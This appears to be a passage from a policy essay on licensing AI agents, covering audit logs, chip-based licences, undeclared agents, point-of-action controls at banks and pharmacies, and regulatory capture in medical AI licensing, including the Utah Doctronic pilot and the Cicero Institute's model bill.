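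Someone also has to review these records. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional oversight doesn't give regulators suitable tools for supervising agents. The EU also splits enforcement of its AI Act between national authorities and a central AI Office, which could delay action, and governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring can keep up with the speed and scale at which agents work. If 100,000 households each had ten bills a month, the bill-paying agent would make a million payments a month. With yearly inspections, a breach that began at a random time would continue for an average of six months before the next visit, and the agent would make about six million payments in that time. Software could compare the bank's records with the agent's log every night, and inspectors could then investigate the differences.

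### Licences inside the chip

A government could also build a licence into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which an AI chip works only if it has a valid licence. The regulator could sign a digital file that allows a particular chip to do a certain amount of computing. The chip would check the signature, count its calculations and stop when it reached the limit, unless the owner obtained a new file. A related mechanism would report the chip's location, to show that nobody had smuggled it to a country under export controls.

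O'Gara and colleagues present chip licences as an option that governments may want in future, but one with serious technical problems still to solve. The chips would have to resist physical tampering, possibly by a foreign state, without revealing their owners' trade secrets. Even if engineers managed this, the chips would suit developer licences better than capability licences, because a chip can count calculations much more easily than it can detect whether they are being used to pay a bill or write a poem.

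High-end data-centre chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule that covered only these would affect very few people. It would also miss AI systems that run on ordinary hardware. Some customers have already connected large numbers of gaming chips to train AI, in breach of NVIDIA's terms of service.

### Agents that don't identify themselves

An agent working inside a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer to the service. Loosemore notes that the service can receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as if the person were clicking. A valid login shows that someone controls the account, but not that a human is using it.

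Banks can look for signs of automation, such as unusually regular typing, but they would make many mistakes. If 10,000 of a bank's million daily logins came from undeclared agents, a detector that caught 80% of the agent logins and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones would flag 8,000 agent logins and 19,800 human logins. About 71% of the flagged logins would therefore be human. Even when the bank correctly identified an agent, it would not know whether the customer had authorised it.

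Openly downloadable models are a bigger problem for licensing. Anyone who runs one on their own computer can remove its identifier and keep no log, and the developer can't cut off their access. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre, which could mean that licences for data-centre chips don't cover them either.

Attackers are already using open models. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a guide to defending against attacks by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen such attacks rise since September. Attackers were using software that security teams had built to test their own defences, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These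 resellers sell unauthorised access to a developer's model. The developer can close a reseller's account but may not know who the real users are, and those users can buy access elsewhere.

These attackers would never have applied for a licence, so the rise is weak evidence of whether ordinary businesses would use unlicensed agents. It does show that a licence can't be the main defence against criminals. The agency also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new abilities. Organisations can fix those weaknesses without knowing who is behind an attack or which model it uses.

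The regulator may know that a foreign provider broke the rules and still be unable to punish it. If the provider has no staff or money in the country, the regulator may not be able to collect any fine, which would make the expected penalty zero even if detection were certain. The regulator has more influence over local banks and pharmacies, which could lose their own licences.

### Control at the point of action

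Banks and pharmacies can prevent some of the harm without detecting the agent. Suppose a customer gives an unlicensed agent her bank password, and the agent tries to pay a forged invoice for $3,000. The bank asks the customer to approve any payment over $500 to a new account on her phone, whoever seems to be making it. She doesn't recognise the company and refuses. An identifier would not have helped, because this agent never presented one.

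A pharmacy can similarly refuse to fill a prescription until it confirms who wrote it, and an online service can ask for a new identity check before it changes the address on an account. These controls inconvenience people who use no agent, because they have to answer the same questions. The controls also fail if the agent can read the customer's phone or if the customer approves everything without looking.

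The regulator can't tell from a blocked payment that someone was using an unlicensed agent, so it could still underestimate how common such agents are. It could borrow a method from the researchers in New Jersey, who learned about young drivers from crashes that those drivers hadn't caused. *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina* uses a similar method to study teenagers who drive without a licence. Similarly, when an airline goes bankrupt, banks refund thousands of customers who did nothing to cause the problem. A bank could ask a sample of them whether an agent had booked the ticket, and which one. Some would forget or lie, and people who fly aren't typical of all customers, but a rough estimate would be better than counting only the agents that identify themselves.

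Some harms never involve a check by a bank, a pharmacy or a similar business. Others bypass such a check, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Someone who asks a model how to make a dangerous virus may have to order DNA later, and the supplier could refuse. But someone who uses a downloaded model to persuade a lonely relative to stop taking her medicine needs nobody's approval. Neither the developer nor the pharmacy sees those messages, and the first outside record of the harm may be her admission to hospital.

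## Where regulatory capture would show up

Regulatory capture could lead a regulator to ignore violations by the companies it licenses, even if it had perfect logs, or to refuse licences to good AI systems to protect the people who compete with them. Both kinds of capture have happened in occupational licensing.

### Influence and capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He listed four things they want from governments: subsidies, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. He expected any occupation with enough political power to try to control who could enter it. For example, the board that regulated American airlines had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

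The public tends to lose because each person has so little at stake. Suppose a licensing rule costs a million households $6 a year each and earns 500 licensed providers an extra $10,000 each. Households lose $6 million and providers gain $5 million. But a provider with $10,000 at stake might well hire a lobbyist, while hardly anyone would write to a legislator about $6.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think people diagnose capture too easily. They say anyone who alleges it should explain what policy would serve the public, show that the actual policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry deliberately caused the change. Lobbying alone doesn't meet this standard. The early midwifery laws saved lives, so they wouldn't meet it either, whatever the doctors behind them wanted.

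Carpenter also describes "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken the rules that apply to them instead of using rules to keep others out. A company that sells medical AI might prefer a weak regulator, whereas Stigler's airlines wanted a strong one that would refuse newcomers.

### Dentists and teeth whitening

The North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. Six of its eight members were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. Dentists in the state had earned substantial fees from whitening teeth since the 1990s, but by 2003 non-dentists were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and only occasionally about possible harm to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling the non-dentists and their suppliers to stop, and they did.

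The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought a case against the board and cited plenty of evidence that the cheaper whitening was safe. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with the FTC 6–3. A board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates now has immunity from federal competition law only if the state actively supervises it. Justice Samuel Alito objected in his dissent that capture is hard to identify and can happen in other ways. He was right, since a board with no dentists could still do what dentists wanted.

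Boards like North Carolina's are common. The legal scholar Rebecca Haw Allensworth examined the membership rules of more than 1,700 state licensing boards for a 2017 article. The rules required about 85% of the boards to have a majority of members from the occupation they regulated.

Allensworth then spent years watching boards at work, mainly in Tennessee. In *The Licensing Racket* (2025), she describes boards that were strict about entry and unlicensed work but lenient with licence holders who harmed people. They pursued hair braiders for working without a licence but let doctors with histories of dangerous prescribing return to practice. Her observations of a few boards don't show how common this is nationally. Such leniency doesn't require corrupt members, because a doctor on a board may find it easier to sympathise with a colleague who could lose his career than with patients she has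 never met.

AI licensing could develop the same pattern, with a demanding entry test and hardly any licences withdrawn. Companies that already had licences would benefit from both.

### Who wants what from medical AI

Capture of AI licensing could go in two opposite directions. Doctors, accountants or lawyers might persuade a regulator to keep out AI systems that would do their work well, since their own licences usually raise their pay. AI companies might persuade it to make licences too easy to get, or to require tests that they can afford and their smaller rivals can't.

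*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of 2026. By the end of July, 33 had become law. Nonalgorithmic cites reporting by the health news site STAT that lobbyists were organising campaigns across several states.

The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician, but in November it called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). Such laws would probably make doctors more willing to use AI, so the AMA isn't simply trying to keep AI out. The Cicero Institute's model bill would similarly limit what injured patients can claim from AI companies during the provisional period. Groups on both sides of the licensing debate therefore want someone else to bear more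 of the cost of mistakes.

The Cicero Institute promotes the bill as good for the industry. In *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), it promises legal certainty for investors and new markets for start-ups, which would not have to wait years for federal clearance of a medical device. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of state legislators and businesses, posted a version of the same bill, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, as a draft for its members to debate.

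KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* describes how AHIP, the health insurers' trade group, criticised one bill and called instead for a consistent national approach to AI. Technology companies have also opposed state rules outside medicine. Axios' *States take the lead policing AI in health care* (2025) reports that Colorado delayed a sweeping transparency law amid strong industry lobbying and other concerns. This is evidence of influence, but to call it capture, we would also need to know whether the law would have helped the public if it had taken effect on time.

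There is still little research on the AI industry's influence. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments work on, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that emphasised the wrong goals. The interviews can help identify where to look for capture, but they don't measure how often it occurs.

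OpenAI's early lobbying illustrates the difficulty. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, and that lawmakers later approved a draft that did not treat them that way. A month earlier, Altman had asked the US Senate to require licences, but only for more capable models, so the two positions are compatible. Both would also have suited OpenAI, which could have sold its existing models freely while future rivals needed permission. But if the European change was good policy, Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, whatever OpenAI's motive.

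### A letter from eleven board members

The most public dispute so far is over Doctronic's pilot in Utah. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eight of the signers were physicians and three were physician assistants.

They argued mainly that a renewal is a medical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. Otherwise, a patient may stay on outdated treatment for years. They also objected to learning of the agreement only after the launch, and wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every such proposal in advance. In the letter, they accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

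Alan Smith, the board's chair, later told Perrone that members had in effect been told they had no say. Perrone also reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the pilot was a doctor.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, so the service already met the normal standard of care. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that many of their suggestions were adopted. They denied that the state had any interest in the company's finances. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and that state law requires it to agree on such letters in public meetings, and invited it to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

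Neither side fully answered the other. The board was worried about renewals that no doctor has assessed, which later stages would allow, but the state's point about physician review covers only the first stage. The board described how doctors should handle renewals, but the AI may often be replacing batch approvals.

The state had a good point about public meetings, since patients should be able to hear why their doctors' regulator wants to stop a service. The same reasoning suggests the state should have discussed the pilot with the board in public before the launch.

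The board and the state both have interests that could bias them. Doctors can earn money from appointments that patients need only to renew a prescription, and a state office created to run AI pilots needs companies to apply. Their next actions would be better evidence of bias than these interests are. The board would look less self-interested if it wanted the same checks on refills that clinics approve in batches, or if it withdrew its objection once the AI had proved at least as safe. The state would look less like a promoter of AI if it ended a pilot that failed.

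The state has kept the pilot going so far, but it now lets a working group from the board help review new proposals. This is far from capture by either side. It gives doctors some influence over later pilots but no veto, which is probably about right.

### Six votes out of nine

The Cicero Institute designed its bill to prevent capture by human professions. Some of the changes between drafts favour AI companies. The table compares the January draft, *The AI Medical Services Act* (2026), with version 2.0, from August.

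| Rule | January | August |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants licences | An 11-member board | A state official, with advice from a nine-member board |
| Who chooses the board | The governor, who can remove members at any time | The same |
| What needs a two-thirds vote | Rules that materially restrict AI or make entry harder | Such rules, and also benchmarks and general licence conditions |
| Recommending a company's own affiliate | Disclose the link and offer two alternatives where possible | Disclose the link |
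| Prompts that push patients to buy something purely for profit | Specifically banned | No specific ban |
| Provisional period | Up to two years | At least two years, unless the company has clearly met the benchmarks |

The longer provisional period is stricter, so the changes don't all favour companies. Dropping the two patient protections looks like a move away from the public interest, but we don't know who asked for it, so it doesn't show capture. The institute published version 2.1 in September, and Nonalgorithmic reports that it keeps the two-thirds vote and the automatic provisional licence.

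Under version 2.0, six of the nine board members must approve a restriction. Four members are licensed health workers, one represents the public, and four are experts in fields such as health technology, ethics or patient safety. The four experts together could block any restriction, because the other members have only five votes. The membership rules don't stop the governor from choosing experts who work for AI companies or invest in them. Even with the board's approval, the official would need substantial evidence of a risk to patients and would have to choose the least restrictive remedy.

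A high threshold blocks both good and bad restrictions. Suppose members decide independently, each with a 60% chance of supporting a restriction that patients need and a 40% chance of supporting one that only protects doctors' incomes.

| Votes needed | Chance that a needed restriction passes | Chance that a protectionist one passes |
|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 73% | 27% |
| Six of nine | 48% | 10% |

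The higher threshold stops most of the protectionist restrictions that would otherwise pass, but it also stops about a third of the needed ones. That might be a reasonable trade if lowering a safety benchmark also required the board's approval. Because the official can lower one without it, standards would tend to fall over time. A simple remedy would be to require the same vote for lowering a benchmark as for raising it.

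A governor could use the power to dismiss members to remove those who had been captured, or to replace a member who kept voting for restrictions. The Cicero Institute promotes the bill as a way to attract high-tech jobs and investment, so a governor who signed it might well want the board to be welcoming to companies.

The automatic licence has a similar bias. A deadline prevents a hostile regulator from leaving applications undecided, which is a real danger when incumbents want AI kept out. But suppose the state has four examiners and each application takes one of them six weeks. They can decide eight cases in 90 days. If 20 companies apply at once, the other 12 could begin treating patients with provisional licences that nobody had decided to grant. Those licences would last at most another 90 days, but officials may find it harder to refuse a company that already has patients.

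Deadlines can affect decisions even when officials meet them. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times, although FDA staff disputed the analysis. A safer rule would require the state to refund the fee and publicly explain the delay when it is late, without granting the licence.

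The Cicero Institute bill would also stop other licensing boards from restricting the use of a licensed AI service. This would prevent a repeat of the teeth-whitening case, but it would also leave a medical board with few options if it noticed a real danger. The bill presumes that AI services are authorised unless someone identifies a specific risk and supports it with data. For a new system, much of that data won't exist until it has treated patients. The bill guards well against capture by doctors but poorly against capture by AI companies.

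### What outsiders could look for

There is rarely a document that proves regulatory capture, but each part of a licensing system can show warning signs. The table uses medical AI as an example.

| Part of the system | If doctors have captured it | If AI companies have captured it |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Only companies that doctors own can apply | Applicants need years of data that only established companies have |
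| Test design | The AI must make no mistakes, although doctors make many | Companies choose the test cases or see them in advance |
| Fees | AI applicants pay far more than it costs to assess them | The regulator depends on fees from a few large companies |
| Exemptions for existing holders | Doctors escape a new safety rule for the same task | Older AI systems skip a test that new ones must pass |
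| Data access | Hospitals withhold the records needed for a fair comparison | Companies keep incident reports from outside researchers |
| Refusals and withdrawals | The regulator refuses systems that do better than doctors | Almost everyone passes, and nobody loses a licence after serious harm |
| Staff moves | Examiners also run practices that compete with AI | Examiners take jobs at companies whose systems they approved |

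Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter showed that a regulator that only wants to avoid approving dangerous products can seem to favour large, established firms, because it knows more about them and so needs less new evidence to approve their products. A higher approval rate for big AI companies would therefore be weak evidence of capture.

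Error rates after approval are more informative than approval rates. If an established company's licensed systems make three serious errors per 10,000 cases and newcomers' systems make one, the regulator has probably been stricter with newcomers than safety required. If both make about two, the difference in approval rates may be justified. The comparison works best for applicants who only just passed, because a few excellent newcomers could lower the newcomers' average even if the regulator treated everyone fairly.

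Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann used a similar approach to study staff moves. They found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that those patents seemed to be of lower quality. Without the second finding, the explanation could be that examiners reasonably approved more applications from firms that did good work and then chose to work there. A regulator of AI agents could have independent examiners retest a random sample of systems approved by staff who later left for the industry.

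All these checks depend on published records. If a regulator announces only the licences it grants, nobody can compare them with its refusals. It should also publish its refusals and the reasons for them, test scores, and the number of serious incidents for each licence holder.

### Many small targets or one large one

Individual capability licences would probably be easier to capture than a developer licence. A board that licenses AI for dental X-rays would interest dentists and a few software companies, but hardly any newspapers. Many of the people who understood its licensing test would work for one of those groups. A national agency that licensed the most powerful models would get much more attention from journalists, legislators and rival companies.

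But that agency would supervise only five to ten large developers, if Ball and Ramakrishnan's count is right. Each would have billions of dollars at stake and would know more about its models than the agency did. The agency would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers. If the developers captured it, the damage would extend to every use of their models.

Suppose a country has ten separate capability licences, each with a 30% chance of capture. The chance that at least one will be captured is 97%, but the chance that all ten will be is less than 1 in 100,000. A single developer licence with a 20% chance of capture would be safer than any one of them, but no other regulator would be there to notice if its regulator's standards slipped. With ten regulators, an outsider could ask why one of them refuses every application or has never withdrawn a licence.

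That calculation assumes that the licences are independent, which they often won't be. Lobbyists can promote the same model bill in every state, and companies can play states off against each other. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that companies facing 50 different sets of rules might decide that smaller states were "not worth it". He was arguing for consistency, and the problem he describes is real. But a small state that fears being left out may also accept a weaker test.

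The Cicero Institute bill would link the states even more closely. It would require officials to license a company that already held a full licence for a similar service in another state. The exceptions cover companies in trouble with regulators, requests for wider powers than the first state allowed, and cases where the first state's rules protect patients materially less. These exceptions would help if the first state had weak laws, but much less if it had strict laws and a captured regulator, because the second state would have to show that the first state's rules were worse. A company could then get its first licence from the most lenient regulator and use it to enter other states.
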